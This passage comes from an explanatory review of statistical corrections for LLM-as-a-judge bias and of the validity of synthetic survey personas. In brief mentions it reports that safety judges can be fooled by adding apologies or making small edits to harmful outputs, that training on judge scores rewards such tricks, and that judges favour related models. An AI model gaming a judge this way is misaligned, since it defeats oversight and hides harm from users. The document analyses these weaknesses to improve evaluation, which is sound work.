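Here n is the number of doubly rated items and N is the number that only the model rated. Suppose that, of the 200 doubly rated answers, the judge passed 24 that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. The corrected interval is then 72% ± 5.5 points, compared with 70% ± 6.4 points for the human sample alone. The judge's uncorrected interval, 80% ± 0.8 points, is much narrower because it reflects only the chance in which 10,000 answers the judge rated, and leaves out the judge's own error of 8 points.

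Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found that such intervals can fail badly on real data. They took users' votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of chatbots, kept a random 10% as the human sample and hid the rest. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, picked the better response in each comparison. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits, so a 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 900 of them. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the interval from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate.

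A human sample can easily stop being random without anyone noticing. A team might ask people to rate the answers that users complained about, or those the judge seemed unsure about, and the judge's error on those answers may be very different from its error on the rest. Public leaderboards often choose the next pair of systems to compare based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most correction methods assume pairs aren't chosen this way, and develops one that allows it.

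The judge also has to be independent of the human sample. If developers keep rewriting the judge's prompt until its ratings match people's on the same 200 answers, the gap will shrink on those answers but may not shrink on the other 9,800. They need a fresh sample of human ratings to measure the remaining gap.

### Giving a poor judge less weight

The basic method can give a less precise estimate than the human ratings alone. Suppose a second judge has the same pass rates as the first but disagrees with people on 60 of the 200 answers instead of 32. The corrected estimate is still 72%, but the interval widens to ± 7.6 points, compared with ± 6.4 from the human ratings alone.

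Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by adding a weight, λ, to the judge's contribution:

estimate = human average + λ · (model's average over all items − model's average on the doubly rated items)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the human sample alone. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two model averages are equal on average and their difference adds no systematic error. Researchers can therefore choose the weight that gives the narrowest interval. Chen and colleagues write it in terms of the covariance between human and model ratings on the same item:

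λ = [N / (N + n)] · Cov(human, model) / Var(model)

The weight is close to 1 for an excellent judge and close to 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. It is 0.65 for the first judge in the example and 0.25 for the second, so the estimates are 71.3% and 70.5%.

| Method | Interval, judge disagreeing on 32 of 200 | Interval, judge disagreeing on 60 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | ± 6.4 points | ± 6.4 points |
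| Correction with λ = 1 | ± 5.5 points | ± 7.6 points |
| Correction with the best λ | ± 5.1 points | ± 6.2 points |

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe the weighted version as "essentially never worse" than either the human sample or the original method. This is guaranteed only for large samples, because researchers estimate λ from the same human ratings and may get it wrong when there are only a few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for these corrections, cites evidence that the original method sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce. The package therefore requires at least 15 human-labelled items. In about 3.7 million simulated trials above that minimum, with various judge biases, the corrected tests kept their false-positive rates at the intended level.

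On the Chatbot Arena data, the weighted method's 90% intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. They were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the unweighted version. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given intervals about as wide as the weighted method's, so correction removed the bias here but saved almost no human effort.

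### Correction from known error rates

Imperfect medical tests pose a similar problem. If a test misses some infections and gives some false alarms, the share of people who test positive can differ from the share who are infected. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

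The correction uses two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. "Good" means that people would pass the answer. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge's pass rate p is made up of good answers it rightly passed and bad answers it wrongly passed:

p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

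θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It would pass 60% of answers from a chatbot whose true pass rate is 50%, and 84% from one whose true pass rate is 90%. The judge overrates the weaker chatbot and underrates the stronger one, so the 40-point gap between them shrinks to 24 points. The shrinkage factor, 0.6, is the formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

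In the running example, people passed 140 of the 200 answers and the first judge passed 132 of these, for a sensitivity of 0.943. It failed 36 of the 60 that people failed, for a specificity of 0.60. The corrected estimate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.543, or 73.7%.

The three methods give estimates of 72%, 71.3% and 73.7% from the same data. Each adds a multiple of the two-point difference between the judge's pass rates to the human figure of 70%. The multiple is 1 in the original method, 0.65 in the weighted one and 1.84 in the correction from error rates. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correction from error rates is the weighted formula with λ set to 1/J.

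The best multiple depends on where the two-point difference came from. If the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000, the difference is due to chance, and enlarging it adds noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, correction from error rates is less precise than even the unweighted method unless the judge is perfect. On their Chatbot Arena data, correction from error rates gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which leaves most possible win rates open.

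But if the two sets of answers differ in quality, the judge understates the difference, and the correction has to scale it back up. Suppose the 200 human ratings are for last year's version of the chatbot, and people would pass only 50% of the new version's answers. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, it passes 67% of the new answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 8-point gap to get 59%, whereas the error-rate formula gives the correct 50%. In simulations where Lee and colleagues varied the share of good answers in the human-rated set between 25% and 75%, only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. On real Chatbot Arena votes, its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six chatbots, but these trials used random splits and so didn't involve a change in quality.

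Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new system can produce badly wrong results, as Fiedler shows. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less reliably (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

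The weighted method, with labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead. It estimated the lead at 15 points, but its interval, from 6 to 24 points, missed the true figure. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each system they compare and the difference between the two, and to make weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. To do that they need labelled answers from every system, so sharing saves much less labour than intended.

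*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for small human samples that introduces a little bias in exchange for steadier estimates. It estimates a system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human ratings make plausible. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When the researchers also grouped the items by the judge's confidence, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative.

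### When the wrong people rate

So far we have assumed that the raters are the people whose opinion matters and that they rate everything they are shown. Neither assumption usually holds, because crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and people often skip unpleasant material or drop out partway through.

Suppose a health chatbot has equal numbers of younger and older users. Younger users would call 80% of its answers helpful and older users 50%, so the true figure is 65%. If four-fifths of the human raters are younger, their average is 74%. If the AI judge calls 80% of the answers helpful whichever group it is asked to represent, prediction-powered inference gives 80 + (74 − 80) = 74%, which matches the raters instead of the users. More ratings from the same panel would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centered near 74%.

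Skipped items cause the same kind of error. If raters avoid the most distressing conversations, and the judge is too lenient about exactly those, the sample rated by both humans and the judge won't reveal the leniency. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) reports how many raters were lost from two well-known collections of human chatbot ratings. In DICES, 19 of 123 raters (15.4%) failed attention checks and were removed from the data. In PRISM, 104 of 1,500 participants (6.9%) filled in the background survey but never rated anything.

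### The doubly robust estimator

Guerdan and colleagues extend the correction to skewed samples. They distinguish the source, meaning the raters and content in the human data, from the target, meaning the people and content that the researcher wants to know about. Their estimate of the average human rating in the target is

θ̂ = (1/N_t) · Σ μ̂(W_i, Ŷ_i) + (1/N_s) · Σ α̂(W_j, C_j) · [Y_j − μ̂(W_j, Ŷ_j)]

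The first sum runs over N_t pairs of a person and a piece of content from the target, none of which has a human rating. W contains the person's characteristics, such as age and gender, and a numerical summary of the text. Ŷ is the rating given by a synthetic persona with those characteristics. μ̂ is a statistical model, trained on the source ratings, that predicts the person's rating of the text. The first term is therefore the average predicted rating in the target.

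The persona rating is only one more predictor, alongside age or the content of the text. It improves the predictions if personas resemble people, and otherwise the statistical model can give it little weight.

The second sum runs over the N_s pairs in the source. Y is the rating a person gave, so the square brackets contain the error in the prediction. The weight α̂ determines how much each error counts, and the ideal weight is

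α = C · ω / π

C is 1 if the person completed the rating and 0 if not. ω is how common such a pair is in the target relative to the source, and π is the probability that such a person completes such a rating. In the health example, older people are 50% of users and 20% of raters, so ω is 2.5. If older raters also skipped half of what they were asked to rate, π would be 0.5 and each rating they completed would have a weight of 5. If every weight is 1 and the prediction is the judge's own rating, the formula reduces to prediction-powered inference.

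The formula is called "doubly robust" because it is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. In the health example, suppose first that the predictions are accurate, at 80% for younger people and 50% for older ones. The first term is then 65%. The prediction errors average zero within each group, so the second term is zero even if the weights are wrong.

Now suppose the weights are correct but the predictions are useless, putting everyone at 80%. The first term is then 80%. The errors average zero for younger raters and −30 points for older raters, who are a fifth of the sample and have a weight of 2.5. The second term is 0.2 × 2.5 × (−30) = −15 points, so the estimate is again 65%. With the same predictions but all weights set to 1, the second term is only −6 points and the estimate goes back to 74%.

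In practice, the predictions and weights are both somewhat wrong. For valid confidence intervals, Guerdan and colleagues require the product of the two errors to shrink faster than 1/√N_t as the data grow. This product can be much smaller than either error. For example, two errors of 10% have a product of 1%. "Either suffices" is a slight simplification, because the theorem also requires both components to keep improving with more data. It doesn't cover a case where one of them stays very inaccurate.

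The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content alike in both settings, which researchers can't check with any amount of source data. A 70-year-old crowdworker paid by the item would have to react to advice about heart failure as a 70-year-old patient does, unless the researchers have recorded whatever makes the two differ. People who skip an item must also be like the people with the same recorded characteristics who rate it. And every kind of person in the target needs some chance of appearing in the source, because researchers can't give extra weight to older people's ratings if no older people took part.

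To test the estimator, Guerdan and colleagues built source and target populations from PRISM, which has helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100, and DICES, which has harmfulness ratings from 1 to 4. In DICES, for example, each source conversation contained one type of harm, while each target conversation contained several. The researchers varied how skewed the source was, how many ratings were missing and how good the personas were. Coverage in the table is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average, so it should be about 0.95. RePPI is a version of prediction-powered inference that fits a more flexible model to the human ratings.

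| Method | PRISM: coverage | PRISM: average error | DICES: coverage | DICES: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas alone | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Human sample alone | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| RePPI | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The doubly robust estimator was clearly the best, although its coverage of 0.86 still falls short of 0.95. Its performance depended heavily on how the weights were calculated. When the researchers estimated ω and π separately and divided one by the other, coverage on DICES was only 0.32. The table uses a version that learns the ratio directly.

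The coverage figures make PPI++ look worse than it was for most practical purposes. Few companies would worry about its average error, which was about one point on a 100-point scale and 0.06 on a four-point scale. But its intervals were so narrow that they still missed the true value. A skewed sample of this kind is most dangerous to someone who relies on the stated margin of error, for instance to certify that a system meets a safety threshold.

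Parts of the test were also artificial. GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings for PRISM, and the researchers simulated which ratings were missing. In the main experiments, they made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the reference ratings, often so that the two had a correlation of 0.6. Ratings from real model personas correlated less well with those of the DICES raters, from 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. Even with these personas, the estimator had much better coverage than RePPI. Since source and target came from the same dataset, the experiments provide little evidence on whether similar people give similar ratings in two different real settings.

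### Modelling how judges differ from people

These methods all correct an average but leave individual ratings unchanged, so they don't help a developer who wants to know which of two particular answers people would prefer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Bridge that adjusts each rating by modelling how the judge's ratings differ from people's.

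Bridge assumes that every answer has a hidden score, Z_human, for how much people like it. The judge responds to the same score, but stretches or compresses it and also reacts to other features of the answer:

Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ · X

X is a list of features such as length, tone and formatting, β is the stretch, and γ has a number for each feature, which measures how far that feature pushes the judge's ratings away from people's. To fit the model, the researchers find how likely the judge is to give each rating, either from the judge's internal probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into Z_judge and use a set of human ratings to find the values of β and γ that best predict what people said. They can then solve the equation in reverse to estimate a human score for answers that only the judge has rated.

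They tested this with six judges on 2,780 responses from a benchmark called BigGen Bench and 5,000 Chatbot Arena battles, using 20 to 320 human labels. Even without features, the adjusted ratings predicted human ratings better than the raw ones, and the stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. A standard logistic regression on the judge's probabilities did about as well on Chatbot Arena but worse on BigGen Bench.

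With the features included, γ shows where judges and people disagree. Maia Polo and colleagues found that, compared with people, all six judges scored longer answers too low on both datasets, although researchers often complain that AI judges favor long answers. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text. Among technical questions alone, the differences were no longer statistically significant, though the smaller sample may be part of the reason.

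Bridge lacks the main protection that prediction-powered inference provides. If judges differ from people in ways that Bridge's equation leaves out, the adjusted ratings can be wrong, and more data won't fix them. A researcher could combine the two methods by adjusting the judge's ratings with Bridge, then using a separate random sample of human ratings to correct any remaining bias in the average. Chen and colleagues point out that better judge ratings make the corrected estimate more precise.

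Bridge also takes people's preferences as the target, whatever they are. It would raise the judges' scores for long answers because people like long answers, even if the extra length adds nothing.

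## The case that matching answers is not measuring opinions

A correction like Bridge can bring a judge's scores very close to people's, but it can't show that people's scores measure the right thing. This is the main concern of researchers who study AI judges and synthetic personas using measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning ideas such as quality, anxiety or conservatism into numbers. They accept agreement with people as evidence, but they object that most studies collect no other evidence, and that models often do badly when researchers look for it.

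Measurement theorists call agreement between two measures of the same thing convergent validity. If a new blood pressure monitor's readings match those of an established one, that is a reason to trust it, provided that the established monitor is accurate and the two have no other reason to agree. Both conditions can fail with human ratings. Suppose people rate summaries for accuracy, but length affects their ratings just as much and is unrelated to accuracy. If the two effects simply add, a judge that scored summaries only by length would correlate 1/√2, or 0.71, with the ratings and 0 with accuracy.

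### Four assumptions about AI judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this argument to AI judges. They examine the reasons widely cited papers give for using judges and find four recurring assumptions: that models can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, make evaluation scalable, and save money. They test these assumptions against seven kinds of validity, each illustrated here with a judge that rates the fluency of summaries.

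| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do they cover everything that fluency includes? |
| Convergent | Do they match other measures of fluency? |
| Discriminant | Are they distinct from scores for other qualities, such as relevance? |
| Predictive | Do they predict things that fluency should affect, such as reading speed? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already know about fluency? |
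| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? |

The belief that models can stand in for human raters rests mostly on convergent validity. Researchers take a benchmark with human ratings, have a model rate the same texts and report how closely the two sets of ratings correlate. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may themselves be invalid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that researchers often gave raters vague instructions and sometimes didn't define the quality they wanted rated.

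The judge may not get the same instructions as the raters. SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, is a common benchmark for validating judges. Its raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later papers that tested AI judges on these ratings. One gave the judge no definition of fluency. Another wrote its own, which added spelling and word choice, and used a scale from 1 to 3. The third used the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A high correlation under these conditions may only mean that the judge's scores and the raters' scores agree on which summaries are good overall.

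One problem with assuming that models are capable evaluators is discriminant validity. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply their own understanding of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. Judges' explanations for their scores can be convincing, but the studies that recommend these explanations didn't check whether they reflected how the judge reached the score, so the explanations support only face validity.

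Developers now use models to write training data, score it and run the final tests, and using judges on this scale creates further problems. Judges tend to favour text from related models, so a system's score can rise simply because its text has come to resemble the judge's. Some safety judges, which screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, also react to surface features. In one study, adding an apology to an unsafe text could make a judge classify it as harmless. In another, small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to accept up to 100% of them.

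Chehbouni and colleagues compare AI judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers welcomed it as a cheap source of human data, but data quality later declined and critics objected to the very low pay. They warn that AI judges may also have hidden costs, such as lost income for crowdworkers. That is a reason to be careful about adopting AI judges, but it has little bearing on whether the judges' scores are accurate.

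The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, many of them with models from 2023 and 2024, so some of the weaknesses it lists may have shrunk since. But its point about human ratings applies to any model, because if the raters each understood a quality differently, their ratings can't validate even a perfect judge.

In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing several people, several models and independent records, such as whether programmers marked a code change as having fixed a reported problem. They say agreement among these sources raises confidence in the findings but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid.

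### Testing the structure of answers

Researchers can test synthetic personas the way psychologists test questionnaires. One test is whether answers to related questions correlate. People who say they feel full of energy at work usually also say they are enthusiastic about their job, and these two answers should correlate more strongly with each other than with an answer about another subject. Another test is whether the scores relate to other traits as theory predicts, for example whether more engaged employees perform better. Such evidence supports construct validity, meaning that a score behaves as the trait it is supposed to measure would.

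Personas can match people's answers to each question taken separately and still fail these tests. Suppose half of a group agrees with one statement and half agrees with another. The same people may agree with both, or the two halves may not overlap. The group's opinions would be very different in these two cases, even though the percentages would be identical.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran a large set of such tests. They started with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and their own performance at work. They then took 100 of these employees, gave 37 models up to eleven facts about each one, such as age, role and size of employer, and had the models answer the same questions as that person. They combined five comparisons into one score from 0 to 1:

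score = (D + C)/4 + (R + M)/5 + G/10

D measures how well the spread of answers to each question matches between people and personas. C is the correlation between two tables, one showing how strongly each pair of questions correlates among people and the other showing the same for personas. R compares how consistently people and personas answer the questions on one scale. M compares the estimated strength of a pathway in which attitudes to change affect engagement, which affects performance. G is based mainly on how often differences between groups, such as managers and other staff, go in the same direction for people and personas.

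The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample. A Gaussian copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.82. This statistical generator copies how often people chose each answer and how their answers were correlated, without using the questions' meaning.

They also trained a classifier to tell real respondents from synthetic ones. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that it rates a random synthetic respondent as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The median AUC across the 37 models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97. For respondents generated by a copula, it was 0.39, no better than guessing.

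Other results show what gave the models away:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation, in scale points) | 1.19 | 0.79 (average) |
| Pairs of related traits too strongly correlated to count as separate | 33% | 67% (average) |
| Strength of the pathway from attitudes through engagement to performance | 0.16 | 0.42 (median) |
| R² when predicting real employees' performance | 0.28 | −0.14 (average) |

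For the last row, the researchers fitted a regression to each group's answers and used it to predict performance scores for real employees whose data they had held back. An R² below zero means the predictions were worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Four models matched the human result, but 20 had a negative R².

The copula had real answers to the same 68 questions and the models did not, so the comparison is less damaging than it may look. Someone who has yet to run a survey has no answers to fit a copula to, and for that person a score of 0.81 from a few facts about each employee is a respectable result. The comparison is a bigger problem for anyone who already has human answers and wants personas to enlarge the sample, since a simple statistical program would do this about as well.

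The score also can't show whether the best models fall short of real people. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) extended the audit to 47 models and compared them with a second sample of 100 real employees. Scored against the original 100 employees alone, the second human sample averaged 0.79, while the best model reached 0.84. Two samples of 100 people can differ a lot by chance in the strength of a pathway or the direction of a small difference between groups, so real people lose points on these components.

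The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. On the spread of answers, the second human sample scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90. The average correlation between questions was 0.22 for people and 0.36 for the median model. This difference in correlation barely affects the overall score, because C compares only the pattern of correlations, not their overall level.

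Inflated correlations can mislead a researcher who uses personas to test a new questionnaire. Psychologists commonly judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer its questions. For standardised answers, alpha is given by the Spearman-Brown formula with the average correlation between questions in place of r. Five questions with an average correlation of 0.22 have an alpha of 0.59, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.7. If the average correlation is 0.36, alpha rises to 0.74, which is above the minimum.

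Newer models did no better. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it scored clearly higher in none. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the 47, at 0.51. The models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, which may have lowered some scores. But in the original audit, more reasoning raised the scores of three models and lowered those of three others.

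### Personas that follow the party line

Synthetic personas are also too consistent in their political opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's views on different issues are only loosely connected, and that consistent ideologies are mainly found among people who follow politics closely. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares personas from 28 models with real respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension explained substantially more of the variation in the personas' answers than in the real respondents' answers.

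When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the demographic traits in the prompts, the links between opinions weakened far more for personas than for people. Much of the personas' extra consistency therefore seems to come from those traits. The personas also lacked many of the smaller patterns that distinguish people with a similar general outlook.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the effect with three models and three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among personas as among people, and party allegiance explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, produced the most extreme figures, but it answered all the questions together while the others answered them separately, which may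 have made its answers more consistent. In Europe, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that personas' answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people.

This matters to anyone interested in people with mixed views. Suppose half of all voters want stricter climate rules, half want lower taxes, and the correlation between the two opinions is −0.2. The share who want both is then 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.2), or 20%. If the correlation among personas is three times as strong, at −0.6, the share falls to 10%. A campaign that relied on the personas would miss half the voters who want both policies, even though its estimate of support for each policy was correct.

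Making personas answer more randomly weakens these correlations. If two opinions have a correlation of 0.6 and random noise cuts the reliability of each answer to 0.5, the correlation between the answers drops to 0.3. The result may look more human, but the correlation falls only because the personas contradict themselves when someone repeats a question. Bang and colleagues found that personas with more random sampling, instructions to be diverse or added life stories had only 33% to 59% of people's test-retest reliability on one of the surveys.

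The researchers' own method gives each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its party, which are more common among personas with less interest. It then adjusts the answers to match human totals overall and within each party. On the same survey, the error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for ordinary personas adjusted to be as consistent as people. The error between two human samples was 1.10, so the method closes roughly half of the gap. But the researchers supplied the looser structure themselves, based on what political scientists had already learned from real people.

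### Digital twins under the same tests

Digital twins have much more information about the person they model, so one might expect their answers to have a more human structure. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, set two requirements for treating twins' answers like people's. The answers must come from similar ideas and processes (construct representation), and the resulting scores must relate to other traits as they do in people (nomothetic span).

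A prompt can fail the first requirement in a way that a human survey cannot. A survey respondent has a real age, whether or not the questionnaire mentions it. But stating in a prompt that someone is 65 may also lead the model to answer as if that person were retired, in poor health or on a certain income. A researcher who changes only the stated age may therefore be changing several things at once.

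Using cue words about personality, stereotypes and morality, Zhang and Ma compared people's word associations with those of three small models that had not been assigned personas. The networks of associated words had broadly similar shapes, but people and models shared fewer than half of the words.

They then used six models to build twins of Toubia and colleagues' participants. Accuracy was 67.8% to 72.0%, close to the original result. But on single questions, most correlations between people and their twins were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced 5 to 11 of 16 experimental effects. In one task, the best strategy was always to bet on the more likely outcome. Only 30% of people did this, but the twins did with every model.

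In the most direct test of structure, Zhang and Ma used two questionnaires about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and extraversion, to check whether each question contributed as much to its trait for twins as for people. On one questionnaire, no set of twins passed, and more than half of the questions contributed differently. On the other, fewer than half of the questions did. When questions contribute differently, a person and a twin can have the same openness score for different reasons, so a researcher can't safely treat the scores as equivalent.

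The twins did best on the personality questions when given everything known about the person. They did nearly as well with only the answers related to the trait in question, and worse with demographics alone. Correcting the twins with a quarter or half of the human sample also brought the relations between traits and other scales closer to those found in people. Zhang and Ma conclude that twins are useful "within validated boundaries", meaning for the kinds of question on which researchers have checked them against people.

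### When prediction is enough

A company that uses personas to choose between shampoos can reply that none of this matters, because it wants to know which product people will prefer. It has evidence that personas can rank products even if their opinions don't relate to one another the way people's do.

This reply is compatible with measurement theory. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė count synthetic answers as valid for a particular use if they support the same interpretations as human answers would. They consider personas good enough for pilot studies that only need the direction of an effect. In the original audit, 36 of 37 models reproduced the correct direction of the pathway from attitudes to performance. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager shifted its answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46.

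The researchers also tested seven other pathways for which the human data showed no significant effect, and the combined answers of all the models showed a significant effect on four of them. Combining the models produces a very large sample, in which even tiny effects can be significant, but the median model still produced two false effects. A pilot study with personas may therefore get the direction of a real effect right but also report effects that don't exist.

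Ranking products is a safer use, because Maier and colleagues checked the average rating of each product, which is what the company needs. If the company then tests the personas' favourites on real people, it will catch most of the bad ideas among them. It will still lose any good ideas that the personas rated poorly.

The reply fails when someone uses the same answers for another purpose. The company might next want to know which customers would buy two products together, or which attitudes lead people to buy. Those questions depend on how opinions are related, which personas may still get wrong even if they rank products accurately. In the audit, a model's overall score correlated only weakly with how well its personas could be used to predict real employees' performance (a rank correlation of 0.21). MiniMax M3 had the highest score, but its R² for predicting performance was −0.24.

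If the company has only a record of good predictions about shampoo, it also needs to run a new check with people before using the method for insurance. It would have some reason to expect the method to work for both products if the personas' answers had the same structure as people's and came from similar considerations.

Predicting people's ratings is enough for an AI judge when a company cares about the ratings themselves, for example when it wants to know which chatbot its users will prefer. With a safety judge, the human labels stand in for actual harm, so predicting them is useful only as far as they reflect that harm. Developers may also use the judge's scores to train new systems. Training then rewards anything that improves the scores, such as adding an apology to a harmful answer, even if apologies made no difference in the sample where the judge agreed with people.

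## What a high agreement score leaves open

Suppose an AI judge and a panel of people each pass or fail the same 100 chatbot answers, and their verdicts match on 85. If the judge was too lenient on 8 of the other 15 and too harsh on 7, its pass rate is only one point too high. If it was too lenient on all 15, its pass rate is 15 points too high, even though the agreement rate is still 85%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, turn this into a general result. Call an answer a false pass if the judge passes it and people fail it, and a false fail if it is the other way round. Then

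agreement = 1 − (false passes + false fails)

bias = false passes − false fails

The judge's bias is its pass rate minus the human one, which equals its false passes minus its false fails, both measured as shares of all the answers. If the agreement rate is r, the two kinds of error add up to 1 − r, so the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The full range is possible only if people passed enough answers and failed enough. If people failed only five answers out of 100, a judge with 85% agreement makes 15 errors, of which at most five can be false passes. At least ten must then be false fails, so the judge's pass rate is at least five points below the human one.

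The consequences for rankings are worse, because the judge may score one system too low and another too high. Suppose people would pass 89% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's. A judge that agrees with them on 85% of each system's answers could pass 74% of A's and 75% of B's. If the judge's agreement rate on each system is r, the ranking is guaranteed to be right only when the human pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points in this example. Leading systems often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the order of two systems that are two points apart would require more than 99% agreement on each.

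Most published agreement rates pool several systems, so they don't show which limit applies to any one system. Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement for GPT-4, but that figure covered pairs of chatbots for which agreement ranged from 70% to nearly 100%.

### Bias that differs between systems

A judge that overrates every system by 15 points still ranks them correctly. If it overrates some systems more than others, the ranking can be wrong, even when its agreement rate is the same for every system.

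Dorner and colleagues show that a judge weaker than the systems it grades can mark most answers correctly and still rank the systems in the wrong order. For example, a judge might grade answers to 100 yes/no questions without an answer key, marking an answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. The judge is right on 80 of the questions. System A gets those 80 right and 5 of the other 20, while system B gets those 80 right and 15 of the other 20, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts every wrong one. It therefore gives A 95 points (80 + 15) and B 85 (80 + 5), which reverses the order even though 80% of its marks for each system are right.

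The researchers found a similar effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4, which answers 84% of the questions correctly, graded Claude Sonnet and simulated better versions of it, which the researchers made by correcting some of its wrong answers. Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Both judges' grades produced rankings far from the true one. These models are old. Developers don't need a judge for questions that have an answer key, but much of the work they now want judged has no key, and the newest system may well be better at that work than the judge.

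Current judges also treat systems unequally. Han and Kim compared five judges' scores with users' votes for systems from different developers. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than voters did and Google's 11.4 points lower. Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems 10.1 points higher and Alibaba's 19 points lower, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems lower than voters did. Collecting more verdicts didn't solve the problem. Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems, and Luna failed to pick it reliably in 16 of them, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to get 22 right. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor result.

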